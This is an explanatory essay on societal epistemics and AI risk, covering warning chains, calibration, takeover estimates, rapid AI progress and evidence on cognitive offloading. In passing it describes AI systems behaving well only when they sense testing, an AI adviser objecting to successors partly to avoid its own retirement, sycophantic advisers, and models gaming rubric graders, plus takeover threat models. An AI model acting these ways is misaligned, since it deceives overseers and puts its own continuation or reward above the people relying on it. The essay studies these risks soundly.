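# Why Societal Epistemics Matters for the AI Transition

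## What is societal epistemics, and where does it enter the handling of AI risk?

Societal epistemics is how well a society notices what is happening, judges it, forecasts what comes next and agrees on what is true. The term covers the people who do this work, from scientists and journalists to building inspectors and voters, and the arrangements that connect them, such as courts, statistical offices, newspapers and, increasingly, AI systems. It matters to the study of AI risk because societies may have to make many large decisions quickly during the AI transition, on evidence that only a few people see at first. The AI transition is the period in which AI comes to do most of the intellectual work that people do now.

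*What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the AI transition, considers epistemic processes good when the people or AI systems that make a society's important decisions hold informed, unbiased beliefs and use as much of the evidence as they practically can. Seger (2023), in *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?*, uses the narrower term "epistemic security" for the resilience of a society's ways of knowing against harmful interference, such as foreign influence operations or extreme polarisation. But a society can also fail to understand its situation without any interference, because nobody took the relevant measurement or nobody shared the result.

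Societal epistemics is different from individual intelligence, though people often confuse the two. A country full of brilliant specialists can still have poor epistemics if what they know stays among them. In a separate essay on how AI could change what people believe, Forethought observes that a lot of useful knowledge sits inside expert communities and spreads slowly. Political and self-serving incentives also distort beliefs today, as Forethought notes, and more clever people with more data would not remove those incentives.

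The ability to coordinate is also distinct from societal epistemics. Every crew in a fishing port may agree that the stock is collapsing and go on fishing, and a nation can mobilise well for a war that began with a false report. The two abilities support each other, though. *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies*, a study for the Alan Turing Institute, treats reliable information as crucial to collective action in a crisis. Good values are distinct too, because they concern what people want. A kind minister with a wrong flood map may still put houses on the flood plain. But better epistemics can also change values, since people who can foresee the consequences of their moral principles, or find the factual dispute underneath a moral one, may come to want different things.

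### From a crack in a dam to a repair

A useful response to a sign of danger takes five steps: people must detect the sign, assess it, tell those who can act, agree that the danger is real, and act in time. Dams are a good example because engineers have written down much of this sequence.

Suppose an inspector walks along an earth dam after a wet winter and finds a crack running across it. That is detection, and it happened only because someone had the job of looking. Next she has to assess what the crack means. FEMA's *Federal Guidelines for Dam Safety* (2013), the American emergency agency's advice to dam owners, recommends four emergency levels. "High flow" means flooding with no apparent threat to the dam. "Non-failure" covers problems such as new seepage, which need investigation but will not by themselves cause the dam to fail. A crack across the embankment counts as "potential failure",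 which means there is still time to analyse, decide and act. "Imminent failure" means that time has run out. A proper assessment therefore estimates how much time is left as well as how serious the danger is.

The inspector cannot evacuate a valley herself, so her finding has to reach the dam's owner and the emergency authorities. FEMA wants a chart, drawn up beforehand, of who calls whom. It usually recommends that no person have to contact more than three or four others, and that callers use plain, nontechnical words. Delay alone can make this step fail. Seger (2026) writes in *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* that after a violent attack in Southport, England, in 2024, official reporting was slow, and invented stories about the attacker's identity filled the gap before the riots that followed.

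Even if the message gets through, the mayor may think that the inspector exaggerates, or the residents may distrust the mayor. Shared acceptance means that the people who must act together take the warning as true and can count on one another to do so. FEMA has no separate step for this and covers it under notification, where it warns that formally declaring a public emergency "can be a very difficult decision". The owner lowers the reservoir and repairs the crack, or the authorities move people out, only after the warning is accepted. Either measure helps only if it comes before the breach.

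*Early warning system* (2017), the definition used by the United Nations' disaster-risk office (UNDRR), divides the same process into four elements (knowledge of the risk, monitoring and forecasting, communication, preparedness) and warns that a failure in one could cause the whole system to fail. As a hypothetical example, if each of the five steps has a 90 percent chance of success once the earlier steps have succeeded, the whole chain succeeds only 59 percent of the time. If the chance for the action step is instead 30 percent, the figure drops to about 20 percent, and perfecting the other four steps would raise it only to 30 percent.

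The first four steps concern belief: what people see, how they judge it, whom they tell and whether the others are convinced. The fifth also needs money, equipment, authority and a reason to use them. In Libya, for example, two dams above Derna burst in a storm in September 2023 and killed thousands; early counts ranged from about 4,000 to 11,300 dead. NDTV's *Libya Dams, That Unleashed Floods, Had Decades-Old Cracks* (2023) cites a Libyan prosecutor who said that the officials managing the dams had reported cracks as early as 1998. An Italian engineering firm later confirmed the cracks and recommended a third dam. The government hired a Turkish company for repairs in 2007, but work began only in October 2010, after payment problems, and stopped within five months when the revolution broke out. An official said that later governments budgeted for the work every year but never did it. Magdy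 (2023), in *Experts had long warned 'consequences will be disastrous'*, adds that state auditors found in 2021 that more than $2 million set aside in 2012 and 2013 had produced no maintenance. The contractor's website, however, claims that it finished its work in November 2012. ABC News' *A Libyan court gives 12 officials prison sentences* reported that in the year after the flood a court convicted 12 current and former officials of mismanagement, negligence and mistakes.

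Detection, assessment and transmission all seem to have worked in those 25 years, but the chain failed at action. On the night of the storm, a second, much faster chain failed at an earlier stage. The municipality urged people to leave the coastal areas, fearing a surge from the sea, while many residents received text messages telling them to stay at home. The head of the World Meteorological Organization thought working warnings and an evacuation could have prevented most of the deaths.

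A ministry that accepts that the cracks exist may still think a collapse very unlikely in any given year. That would be a fault of assessment, so "they knew and did nothing" is a little too simple. Repaired dams might also have failed in that storm. Incentives affect the belief steps as well. An inspector who fears for her job may leave a crack out of her report, and an owner who would have to pay for repairs has a strong motive to doubt the engineers.

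### Calibration and common knowledge

Two ideas from probability and game theory make the second and fourth steps more exact.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If an engineer gives each of fifty cracks a 10 percent chance of widening within a year, about five should widen. If twenty do, her estimates were far too low. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful, because an engineer who gives every crack the average rate is perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding which dam to repair first. Measuring calibration also takes many comparable cases, so nobody can check the calibration of a single forecast of a 20 percent chance of AI catastrophe. Forethought suggests a partial solution for AI forecasting systems, which is to learn from questions that resolve within one to twelve months which kinds of argument lead to accurate forecasts,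 then apply the lessons to longer-range questions. That works only if the arguments that do well over months also do well over years.

A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, knows that the others know that they know it, and so on. Bank runs show why the extra layers matter. Seger recounts how, in 2019, false rumours on WhatsApp led customers to withdraw money from Metro Bank, a British bank that was solvent throughout. A customer who was sure that the bank was sound could still have had good reason to withdraw her money if she expected the others to believe the rumour, since enough withdrawals can ruin a healthy bank. Private letters reassuring each customer would not settle her doubt about the others, but an announcement that they all heard together and trusted might.

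### What someone would have to notice about AI

Writers on AI risk mostly worry about four things, and each has its own signs and its own deadline.

Misaligned systems are AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Someone would have to notice the problem in tests or in ordinary use, even if a system behaves well only when it has cues that it is being tested. They would have to do so before such systems have so much access and autonomy that people can no longer reliably correct them or switch them off.

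Misuse means that people use AI to do harm, for instance to build a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Developers need to find out before release which dangerous tasks a model makes easier, and for whom. This matters most when they plan to let anyone download the model, because they cannot recall the copies.

AI could also concentrate power by letting a small group do what rulers have always needed many people's cooperation to do. The signs would include who controls the most powerful systems, whose instructions they follow, and whether outsiders can check. Others have to notice these signs while soldiers, officials, employees and courts can still refuse to cooperate.

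Much of the literature uses the term "gradual disempowerment" for a gradual loss of human influence, in which firms and governments hand one decision after another to AI until people's work and votes carry little weight. There may be no culprit and no single event. Someone would have to follow slow trends across many institutions and judge that together they amount to a loss of influence. They would have to do this before people lose the economic and political leverage needed to reverse the trends, and nobody can say when that would happen.

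All four deadlines fall before the worst of the harm is visible. The crack in the dam was visible, and engineers have seen many like it. For AI, the evidence may consist of test results, near misses and forecasts, which decision-makers (the few people in AI companies and governments whose choices directly shape AI development) can more easily dispute.

### Mistakes, collective-action problems and malice

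The benefit of more accurate beliefs depends on why things are going wrong. One way to find out is to imagine that everyone involved suddenly held accurate beliefs and ask who would act differently.

A mistake, or unforced error, is a harmful choice that the chooser would not have made with accurate beliefs, such as the minister's decision to put houses on the flood plain. Forethought's 2024 essay attributes most of the risk of an AI takeover to such errors.

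In a collective-action problem, each party does better by acting in a way that leaves all worse off, and accurate beliefs may not change what anyone does. Suppose two towns lie below the cracked dam, and each can put 5 million euros into repairs. Each contribution spares each town 4 million in expected flood damage. A town that pays spends 5 million to save itself 4 million, whatever the other town does, so neither pays. If both paid, each would spend 5 million and save 8 million. Both mayors can know all these figures and the dam will still go unrepaired, unless something such as a binding agreement or a common tax changes what each town gains by refusing. Races between AI developers may have this structure.

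Malice covers cases where someone wants the harm or accepts it to get something else. Teaching a saboteur more about dams makes him more dangerous. But if everyone else knows more, they may catch him in time.

Real cases mix the three. In an attack with a biological weapon that an AI model helped to design, the attacker acts from malice. The company that released the model may have mistakenly judged it harmless, or it may have known it was dangerous and released it anyway because its competitors were about to do the same. Better epistemics would have prevented the release in the first case, but perhaps not in the second.

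### Important, necessary or sufficient

Three claims about societal epistemics and AI are often made together, although they need quite different evidence. The most modest is that improving societal epistemics would considerably lower the chance that the AI transition goes badly. This would be false if beliefs had little influence on what companies and governments do, or if new knowledge helped reckless actors as much as careful ones.

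The second claim is that good epistemics is necessary: without it, the transition will go badly. Seger argues for something close to this about catastrophic risks in general. She argues that societies need more epistemic security than before to prepare for the crises they face, even if it isn't especially poor today or getting much worse. Necessity is a strong claim, because a single realistic path to a good outcome without good epistemics would refute it. Such a path might exist if the AI transition leaves enough room for error, for instance because misalignment proves easy to avoid.

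The third claim is that good epistemics is sufficient, meaning that a society would come through if it understood its situation. The two towns are a counterexample to the simplest version of this claim. A defender can reply that people who really understood their position would see the value of a binding agreement and try to make one. The reply has some force, but agreements take time to negotiate and enforce, so the understanding would have to come well before the flood.

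## Why might good reasoning decide whether AI risks are handled in time?

The main argument that better societal epistemics would make the AI transition safer is that it would help people avoid mistakes. Hardly anyone with power over AI wants a catastrophe, so if one happens, somebody has probably misjudged something. Lukas Finnveden makes this argument in his 2024 essay for Forethought and gives a rough numerical estimate. Other writers add that decisions may have to be made much faster than they are now, and that better ways of checking claims would restrain people who mean harm.

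### Nobody wants it, many underestimate it

Finnveden's main concern is AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people. He believes that the vast majority of powerful people do not want this to happen, but that many of them underestimate the risk. He concludes that most of the risk comes from avoidable mistakes. He writes that his probability of a takeover would fall by more than half if he expected people to hold reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about the risk.

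Most powerful people would almost certainly rather not lose control to a machine, since an executive who releases an AI system that takes over loses out along with everyone else. But a head of government may still accept a 5 percent risk of takeover to keep a rival from building the same system first. Finnveden counts such races as a further source of risk.

The premise about underestimates is easier to contest. Nobody knows the true risk, so in practice "underestimating" it means estimating it lower than Finnveden does. A reader who thinks the chance of a takeover is one in a thousand could accept the form of the argument and conclude that calibrated leaders would worry less than they do today. That reader would also see little to gain, since halving a 0.1 percent risk removes 0.05 percentage points, compared with ten points for a 20 percent risk.

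The argument also requires that people who saw the risk correctly would act on it and would be able to. Finnveden expects that a state which saw a significant chance of takeover would stop races between its own developers. He is less sure how an international race would end, but he is fairly optimistic that it would stop if everyone involved put the chance at, say, 20 percent or more. He gives no evidence for either expectation. He argues similarly that the vast majority of powerful people don't want human extinction either, and he strongly suspects that they could stop the exceptions from becoming able to cause it. This argument depends heavily on whether they could, because a small group with an engineered pathogen might be enough to cause extinction. He gives no figure for extinction.

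In January of the same year, Finnveden had made a weaker claim in Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024). He wrote that most of the existential risk from misaligned AI comes from people underestimating dangers that turn out to be real, and that excellent, trusted advice on the likelihood of misalignment would significantly reduce that risk. Trust is important because a correct forecast doesn't help executives who don't believe it. The later estimate assumes that people already hold good beliefs, so it covers how much those beliefs would help but not how likely people are to form them.

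It may also overstate what better beliefs would do by themselves. If Finnveden learned that leaders were going to be well calibrated, he would also learn other things, for instance that the warning signs had been clear or that governments listened to competent advisers. Those facts would lower his probability of a takeover even if the leaders' beliefs had no effect. Someone who improves leaders' beliefs when the evidence is unclear and governments are weak should therefore expect a smaller gain.

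### How much of the risk would accurate beliefs remove?

If mistakes account for a share m of the risk, and accurate beliefs would remove a fraction r of that share without changing anything else, the total risk would fall by a fraction m × r. Accurate beliefs would therefore halve the risk only if m × r is at least 0.5.

Suppose that the chance of a takeover is 10 percent, that 70 percent of this risk is due to mistakes (m = 0.7), and that accurate beliefs would remove 80 percent of that part (r = 0.8). Then m × r is 0.56 and the risk falls to 4.4 percent, in line with Finnveden's estimate. If mistakes make up only half of the risk and r stays the same, m × r is 0.4 and the risk falls to 6 percent. If mistakes account for less than half of the risk, better beliefs cannot halve it by preventing mistakes, because r cannot exceed 1.

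Accurate beliefs would, by definition, have prevented an unforced error, but r is still less than 1 because beliefs can become accurate too late, or stay wrong at one company out of ten. Finnveden also asks only for calibrated beliefs, and a calibrated person can be unlucky. An executive who correctly puts the danger of each release at 5 percent, and thinks the gamble worth taking, will release a dangerous system about one time in twenty.

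There is little direct evidence about m. The closest thing to a general claim about it is in *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, a profile from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. According to the profile, most harmful decisions happen because people misunderstand a situation, don't foresee the consequences, or fail to find a solution that is better for everyone. Its examples are companies that pollute rivers and governments that start unnecessary wars. If the profile is right, malice accounts for a small share of the harm. But m could still be low, because the profile groups ignorance with failures to find a better solution, which are often collective-action problems.

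War shows why a lack of information and a lack of trust should be counted as separate problems. As 80,000 Hours notes, the political scientist James Fearon argues that leaders often fight when a settlement would leave both sides better off, because they have trouble sharing information or making reliable commitments. Better knowledge could solve the information problem, but two states that know each other's strength exactly may still go to war because neither trusts the other to keep a bargain.

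The best evidence of how much mistakes about the risk affect behavior would be how people act once they believe the risk is high. If executives who put the chance of AI takeover at 20 percent build as fast as those who put it at 1 percent, then mistakes about the risk explain little of what either group does.

### What is a test worth before a release?

Testing can improve beliefs about a particular AI system. Decision theorists measure the benefit as the value of information, which is how much better a decision is expected to turn out because of what one learns before making it.

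A company might have a new AI system with a 5 percent chance of being dangerous. If releasing a safe system is worth 10 units, releasing a dangerous one is worth −100, and delay is worth 0, then releasing the system without testing it has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5. This is higher than the value of delay, so a company with perfectly calibrated beliefs releases the system and accepts a 5 percent chance of disaster.

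Now the company gets a test that catches 80 percent of dangerous systems and raises a false alarm for 10 percent of safe ones. It releases the system if the system passes and delays if it fails. The expected value becomes 0.95 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.2 × 100 = 7.55. So the test is worth 3.05, and the chance of releasing a dangerous system drops from 5 percent to 1 percent. A perfect test would be worth 5.

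The whole gain comes from releases that the company calls off. At these stakes, it should release whenever the chance of danger is below about 9 percent, the point where expected gains and losses cancel. An alarm raises the chance to about 30 percent, so the company delays. An alarm from a poorer test, which catches 60 percent of dangerous systems and raises false alarms for 40 percent of safe ones, would raise the chance only to about 7 percent. The company should then release the system whatever the result, so the poorer test is worth nothing. The good test is also worthless to a company that has promised its investors a launch date and will keep it regardless of the result.

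An underestimate of the kind Finnveden worries about has the same effect. Suppose the manager believes the chance of danger is 1 percent when it is really 5 percent. After an alarm from the good test, he correctly updates his estimate to about 7.5 percent. That is still below the 9 percent threshold, so he releases the system. Correcting his starting estimate would cut the chance of disaster from 5 percent to 1 percent, but only because he has the test. Without it, he would release the system even if he started from the right estimate, because 5 percent is also below the threshold.

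Accurate beliefs can also fail to help when most of the harm would fall on others. If the company itself bears only 20 of the 100 in losses from a disaster, it does better to release the system unless the chance of danger is above one third, so it has reason to ignore a 30 percent warning. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), suggest mandatory tests for alignment and dangerous capabilities before release, "tied to conditions for release". The conditions make the tests valuable here because the company must then act on the results. They think such rules would probably need international agreement, since otherwise countries without them would gain an advantage.

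The stakes in the example are mild for a catastrophe. If the loss from releasing a dangerous system is 1,000 instead of 100, the company should not release the system untested or even after a pass, because the remaining 1.2 percent chance of danger is too high. The test is worthless again, this time because a pass isn't reassuring enough. When the harm could be irreversible, a society may need far better tests before any of them can help it decide whether to release a system.

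### Decades of change in a few years

All of this assumes there is time to run a test and think about the result. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue there may be very little, because AI that can do the work of human researchers would probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade.

The paper's reasoning starts from trends in early 2025. The cost of running an AI model at a given level of performance was falling about tenfold a year, and the computing hardware available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends let the number of AI systems at a given level grow about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5 percent. The growth in AI systems hardly affects total research effort today, because people still do most research. But if the trends hold until AI systems contribute as much as all human researchers do, total research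 effort would start to grow at something like the AI rate. The paper acknowledges that the trends may not hold that long, since scaling could end or progress could slow.

MacAskill and Moorhouse show what such a pace would mean for decisions by imagining the century after 1925 at ten times the speed. The Second World War would have taken about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Kennedy's brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision forced on them within twenty-four hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

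If everything sped up equally, history would take the same course in less time, but technology can speed up while people go on thinking, talking and learning at the old pace. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares a tenfold speed-up to living through the real century awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Many institutions also have fixed timetables. The American drug regulator must announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead, which the paper gives as a possible reason why a key meeting on a COVID-19 vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results. At ten times the speed, a delay of that length would see almost ten months' worth of change at the ordinary pace.

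This is a good argument that keeping pace would be hard, but it is less clear how much improving reasoning would help. Suppose a government usually needs seven months to detect a danger, assess it and convince the key decision-makers, and then three months to pass a rule. If progress were ten times faster, more than eight years' worth of change would happen in those ten months. If AI tools cut the first seven months to one, a little over three years' worth of change would still happen before the rule took effect, most of it during the three months of rule-making, which better reasoning didn't shorten. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect human brains and institutional schedules to remain a bottleneck even with superintelligent advisers. In its 2026 essay on how AI could change what people believe, Forethought lists keeping pace among the benefits of better epistemics, but it doesn't estimate the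 size of that benefit and acknowledges that progress could become too fast for even the best tools to help.

Preparation may therefore matter more than quick thinking. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse found it remarkable how few key decision-makers had recognised that such an acceleration was possible. That may have changed since, but they also describe a problem that greater awareness would not solve. If each advance is modest, people may never agree that something serious has begun. They propose agreeing on a trigger point beforehand, such as when AI has automated half of machine-learning researchers' work. If the trigger is public and easy to check, the fact that it has been reached could become common knowledge, and nobody would have to argue during the acceleration about whether it had started.

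Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a much slower course. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they write that the use of AI in a broad set of fields lags decades behind its invention, largely for safety reasons. One of their examples is a sepsis prediction tool from the health-software company Epic, which seemed highly accurate in the company's own validation but in hospitals missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alerts. Experiences like that make hospitals cautious, which slows adoption. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists. Both sides could be partly right, about different dangers. Slow adoption in hospitals gives society time to deal with harms that need wide use, but it protects much less against a system that becomes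 dangerous inside the company that built it.

### Having the tools before the danger

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues for building AI that helps people reason, because people handle new problems better if they see them coming and have good ideas about what to do. Forecasting systems with a strong record could warn of new technologies and give rivals who trusted them similar expectations. Fact-checking systems could show people which sources are reliable, so that misplaced trust doesn't stop them from working together. AI that helps with philosophy could keep humanity from making subtle but disastrous moral errors.

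These benefits are plausible, but Forethought asserts each in a sentence or two, without citing a trial or a case history. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a little evidence, including an experiment in which brief conversations with GPT-4, a 2023 model, lowered people's confidence in a range of conspiracy theories by about 20 percent. The effect lasted a couple of months. They also report that people who accept a correction on an isolated fact can keep the political view that the fact supported, or hold it more firmly. The experiment shows that AI can weaken some false beliefs, but not that people would end up better informed if others used AI's ability to persuade to argue for falsehoods.

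Forethought argues that the market will eventually produce most useful applications, so nobody should expect to bring one forward by decades. But some tools lack a commercial incentive or are hard to imagine in advance, and extra money and staff might bring these forward by many months or even years. During rapid progress, even a small speed-up can reverse the order in which a danger and its remedy arrive. Suppose AI that can help design a pathogen is 18 months away, and a screening tool that would catch such attempts is 20 months away. Speeding up the tool by three months would make it available a month before the AI. If the tool were 30 months away, the same speed-up would still leave nine months without protection.

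Finnveden gives a reason to expect that AI will, by default, become good at building technology before it becomes good at understanding the world. People who build technology usually find out quickly whether it works, so developers can train AI on such tasks with plenty of feedback. Feedback on forecasting, policy and strategy is slower and messier, and political bias gets in the way. He suspects, but isn't confident, that it would be good for AI to become better at understanding the world relative to building new things, because new technologies can cause accidents or fall into the wrong hands.

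80,000 Hours draws on Forethought's article for much of its own case, so the two do not count as independent support. It adds that products often arrive long after they become possible. Its example is COVID-19 vaccines, which came only in late 2020 although researchers had proven the underlying mRNA technology by the mid-2000s. The example is weaker than it looks, because nobody could have made the vaccine before the virus appeared. The two organisations differ in how far they trust the argument. Forethought thinks around 30 percent of people working on existential risk should already be focusing on such applications, including tools for coordination and for specific dangers. 80,000 Hours wants perhaps a few hundred more people in the field, warns that some of the work will achieve little or do harm, and is unsure which projects would be most useful.

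### People with something to hide

Better epistemics could also constrain people who are not mistaken. Forethought's 2026 essay claims that good tools would make it harder to manipulate public information and to hide risky actions. Its proposed tools would add context to misleading posts anywhere online, highlight persuasive but slippery wording, trace claims back to their origin and show how often a speaker has been right before. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) describes a similar role for AI agents, which could serve as an "epistemic backstop" by flagging fallacies and factual errors in political debate as they occur, provided that their developers ground them robustly in factual accuracy and critical reasoning.

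That proviso assumes away much of the difficulty, and neither text reports a test of such tools against a determined manipulator. Forethought gives one reason why defenders might have the advantage, though it says it has not explored the question deeply. Politicians could adapt to a rhetoric checker by using subtler language, but the recorded origin of a claim is hard to fake. Forethought argues at greater length that good and bad epistemics both tend to reinforce themselves, which would make early progress on such tools more valuable.

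Exposure would work by changing incentives. For example, if a company would gain 10 by concealing a failed safety test undetected and lose 30 if caught, concealment is the better choice as long as the chance of discovery is below 25 percent. Tools that raise that chance from 20 to 30 percent would make honesty the better choice, even for an executive whose view of AI risk has not changed.

This adds a term to the earlier arithmetic, which assumed that accurate beliefs affect only mistakes. If mistakes make up half of the risk and accurate beliefs remove 80 percent of that half, the total risk falls by 40 percent. If easier exposure also removes 20 percent of the other half, the total risk falls by another 10 percentage points, for a combined reduction of half. But the added effect could instead increase the risk, if learning about powerful AI makes some people more eager to race for it or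 better able to misuse it.

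## Why not wait for advanced AI to improve our reasoning?

An obvious objection to working on societal epistemics now is that AI will soon do the work better. AI systems already read faster and can draw on more facts than any person. If anyone can get a well-reasoned opinion on AI policy from a cheap system in a few years, people who build forecasting tools or study strategy today may be wasting their effort. Finnveden's *Project ideas* calls this one of the best arguments against working on such questions today. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* strengthens the objection by arguing that, as AI automates research and development, anyone willing to use enough computing power will be able to build strong reasoning tools quickly.

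The objection is stronger the more likely AI help is to come in time. If there is an 80 percent chance that good AI advice arrives before the decisions it would inform, early work still matters in the other 20 percent of cases, so it keeps a fifth of its expected value. It keeps more if some of its benefits last after the advice arrives.

### Advisers that warn against building their successors

Some writers on AI risk go further and suggest that AI advisers could prevent the worst outcome, an uncontrolled intelligence explosion in which AI systems build ever more capable successors faster than people can check them. A system with enough strategic competence might conclude that this is too dangerous while nobody knows how to align the successors. It would warn the executives and officials who consult it, and they might agree to a pause. The system might also have its own reason to object,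 because a company that builds a better model retires the old one. The idea appeals most to people who expect AI of roughly human ability to be trustworthy but doubt that anyone could control what comes after it.

Its supporters also describe how it could fail. Developers have a commercial motive to train models not to raise concerns about AI development. Sycophantic models may give an ambitious executive the advice he hopes for. Different models may also give different advice, which could be enough to start a race.

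For example, suppose two companies each gain 10 if both pause and 2 if both race. A company that races alone gains 6, and one that pauses alone gains 0. If their advisers convince both companies of these stakes, each will pause as long as it expects the other to. But if one company's adviser plays down the danger, so that racing alone seems to be worth 12, that company will race whatever the other does. The other will then race too, because it would gain 2 by racing and 0 by pausing.

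To prevent such failures, people would have to test whether models reason honestly and find ways for groups that rely on different models to compare conclusions. Anyone who hopes AI advisers will improve our reasoning therefore has a reason to start that work early.

### Help that comes after the decision

Finnveden first replies that it is unclear whether AI will, by default, be able to analyse these problems before or after it has the capabilities that cause them. This uncertainty is a particular problem for anyone hoping to rely on AI advisers, because a system able to foresee an intelligence explosion may be nearly able to start one.

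People would also need time to learn whether to trust an AI system's judgment. Suppose a new forecasting system gives many events a probability of 80 percent. Luck alone would typically move its success rate up or down by about 8 points after 25 of those events have been decided, and by about 4 points after 100. More computing power would produce more forecasts, but the events would take just as long to happen. Developers can also test a system on past events, provided that it hasn't already seen the outcomes. Such tests would help with ordinary questions, but much less with the AI transition, which has no close precedent.

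### Fast progress where answers are easy to check

Finnveden doesn't say which AI skills will develop first, but some people think technical skills are already advancing faster. Developers can reward a model for answers that a program can check, which works well for mathematics and code but badly for long-range strategy, philosophy and much of social science. Users' reactions also give quick feedback on persuasion and flattery, so AI could become good at influencing people before it becomes good at advising them.

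People who hold this view point out from everyday experience that they still can't rely on an AI system to tell them whether a paper in an unfamiliar field is sound. They see little or no improvement in this, while AI systems are improving quickly at mathematics and coding. This is an impression rather than a measurement, and it is hard to judge because a reader who doesn't know the field might not notice if the answers got better.

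Others disagree, saying that models are still poor at noticing and correcting their own mistakes but have been improving, and that researchers are trying several ways to speed this up. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* mentions a technique that may help, in which a second model grades the first one's answers against a rubric, a list of criteria for good work. This lets developers train models with rewards in fields where no program can check the answer. It weakens the claim that such training can't work for strategy or philosophy, but much depends on the rubric. A model could learn to write what graders consider a good strategy paper without learning which strategies work.

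AI systems need far more examples to learn from than people do, and philosophy and grand strategy offer few. If better advice in these fields requires AI that can learn from as few examples as people do, the same advance could make AI more capable at everything, including dangerous work. Some who favour early effort would instead collect examples of good reasoning about vague questions, or have existing models check one another in structured debates. They hope this would improve the advice without making the underlying models much more capable.

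### Good methods help people find better ones

The second reply is that a society in a bad epistemic state may be unable to use good advice from advanced AI. People judge a new method by the methods they already have, so those with bad methods may reject a better one that people with sound methods could recognise and adopt. Finnveden worries that a society's epistemic state could become bad enough that people no longer have the judgement to switch.

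Forethought's essay *The good, the bad and the ugly*, on how AI could change what people believe, cites the Scientific Revolution and the Enlightenment as cases where good epistemics reinforced itself. Its example of bad epistemics reinforcing itself is Scientology, which treats psychiatry's rejection of its claims as evidence of a conspiracy. A member who accepts that explanation will count each new criticism as further proof of the conspiracy.

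Forethought adds two feedback loops that are specific to AI. In the first, developers train new models partly on text that older models wrote, so errors can pass from one generation to the next. There is already a lot of this text. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* cites an estimate that AI wrote some or all of about 9 percent of newly published American news articles. In the second loop, early AI systems shape what users expect, and companies then build what those users want. If people get used to confident answers without sources, a more careful product may not sell.

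*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues) uses a mathematical model to study how AI that pools information affects what people learn. Some ways of weighting the AI's training data reliably improve learning across a broad class of environments if the system updates slowly enough, but none do if it updates too quickly. Systems trained on local or topic-specific data improve learning in every environment in the model. The effect on learning therefore depends on how developers build these systems, which is a reason to think about their design before one approach becomes standard.

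Improvements that lead to further improvements can still level off. If a gain of 10 points leads to another 5, then 2.5 and so on, the total approaches 20. The total keeps growing without leveling off only if each round produces at least as much as the one before. Forethought doesn't estimate how strong the feedback is, and a few historical examples aren't enough to determine it.

Forethought concedes that several forces limit how far epistemics can shift in either direction. Distorting what people believe takes effort and willing helpers, and it can provoke opposition. Keeping standards high also takes effort, and people may neglect it while things are going well. Liars adapt to better fact-checking, and people who have lost trust in their sources look for new ways to assess claims. Reality and contact with other countries and communities also limit how wrong beliefs can become. Forethought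 replies that automated labour could make it much easier to keep pushing in one direction, while people and institutions still adapt at human speed. It thinks it "decently likely" that epistemics will become much better or much worse than ever before. That forecast is about an unfamiliar situation, but the case for early work needs only the weaker claim that some bad habits would be hard to undo.

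### Does using AI weaken judgement?

Waiting is riskier if people's judgement gets worse in the meantime. In their review *AI Epistemic Risks*, Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) argue that AI could worsen it through three mechanisms. AI can persuade and manipulate people, sometimes without anyone intending it, as when a model flatters a user's delusions. It also encourages cognitive offloading, or leaving mental work to a tool. And feedback loops between people and AI systems can narrow the range of ideas that both draw on. Yang and colleagues think these loops are already making ideas more alike and may later split people into separate groups. They also think the three mechanisms probably strengthen one another.

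The evidence on offloading comes mostly from studies of individuals. Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) measured brain activity while people wrote essays, some with a language model and some without help. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) reports that the AI users showed lower neural connectivity and that a large majority could not quote from their own essays afterwards. When the AI users later wrote without help, they did worse than people who had never used the tool. Kallel and El Louadi consider this weak evidence, because the study was small and short and neuroscientists dispute whether lower connectivity means worse thinking.

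Gerlich (2025) found that people who often used AI tools did worse on critical thinking. But he studied people at a single point in time and relied on their own reports of AI use. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes, people who already differed in skill or motivation may have used AI differently. Randomised trials avoid this problem because chance decides who gets AI help. In a series of such trials, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found both effects. These trials are better evidence of a causal effect on individuals, but they don't show that institutions will make worse judgments.

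The best evidence about shared knowledge comes from Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers answer one another's questions. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024) found that the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, relative to similar platforms and to regions where access to ChatGPT was restricted. More programmers seem to have solved their problems in private. Kallel and El Louadi point out that the reasoning may have moved to chats and company wikis, where researchers can't see it. They also cite field studies in which AI made workers more productive. If workers spend the time they save on harder problems and share what they learn, public knowledge could even grow.

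Yang and colleagues conclude that humanity's ability to handle other risks, from AI or elsewhere, may depend on how epistemically resilient its institutions are. Epistemic decline would then differ from most other dangers because it would weaken the response to all of them. In the hypothetical chain from evidence to response, five steps that each had a 90 percent chance of success gave a 59 percent chance overall. If decline lowered the chances for assessment and shared acceptance to 70 percent each, the overall chance would fall to about 36 percent for every danger handled by the same institutions. But the evidence is strongest for individuals working alone, and a regulator with several experts and formal reviews may be able to make up for one person's weaker judgement.

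### When accurate advice depletes shared knowledge

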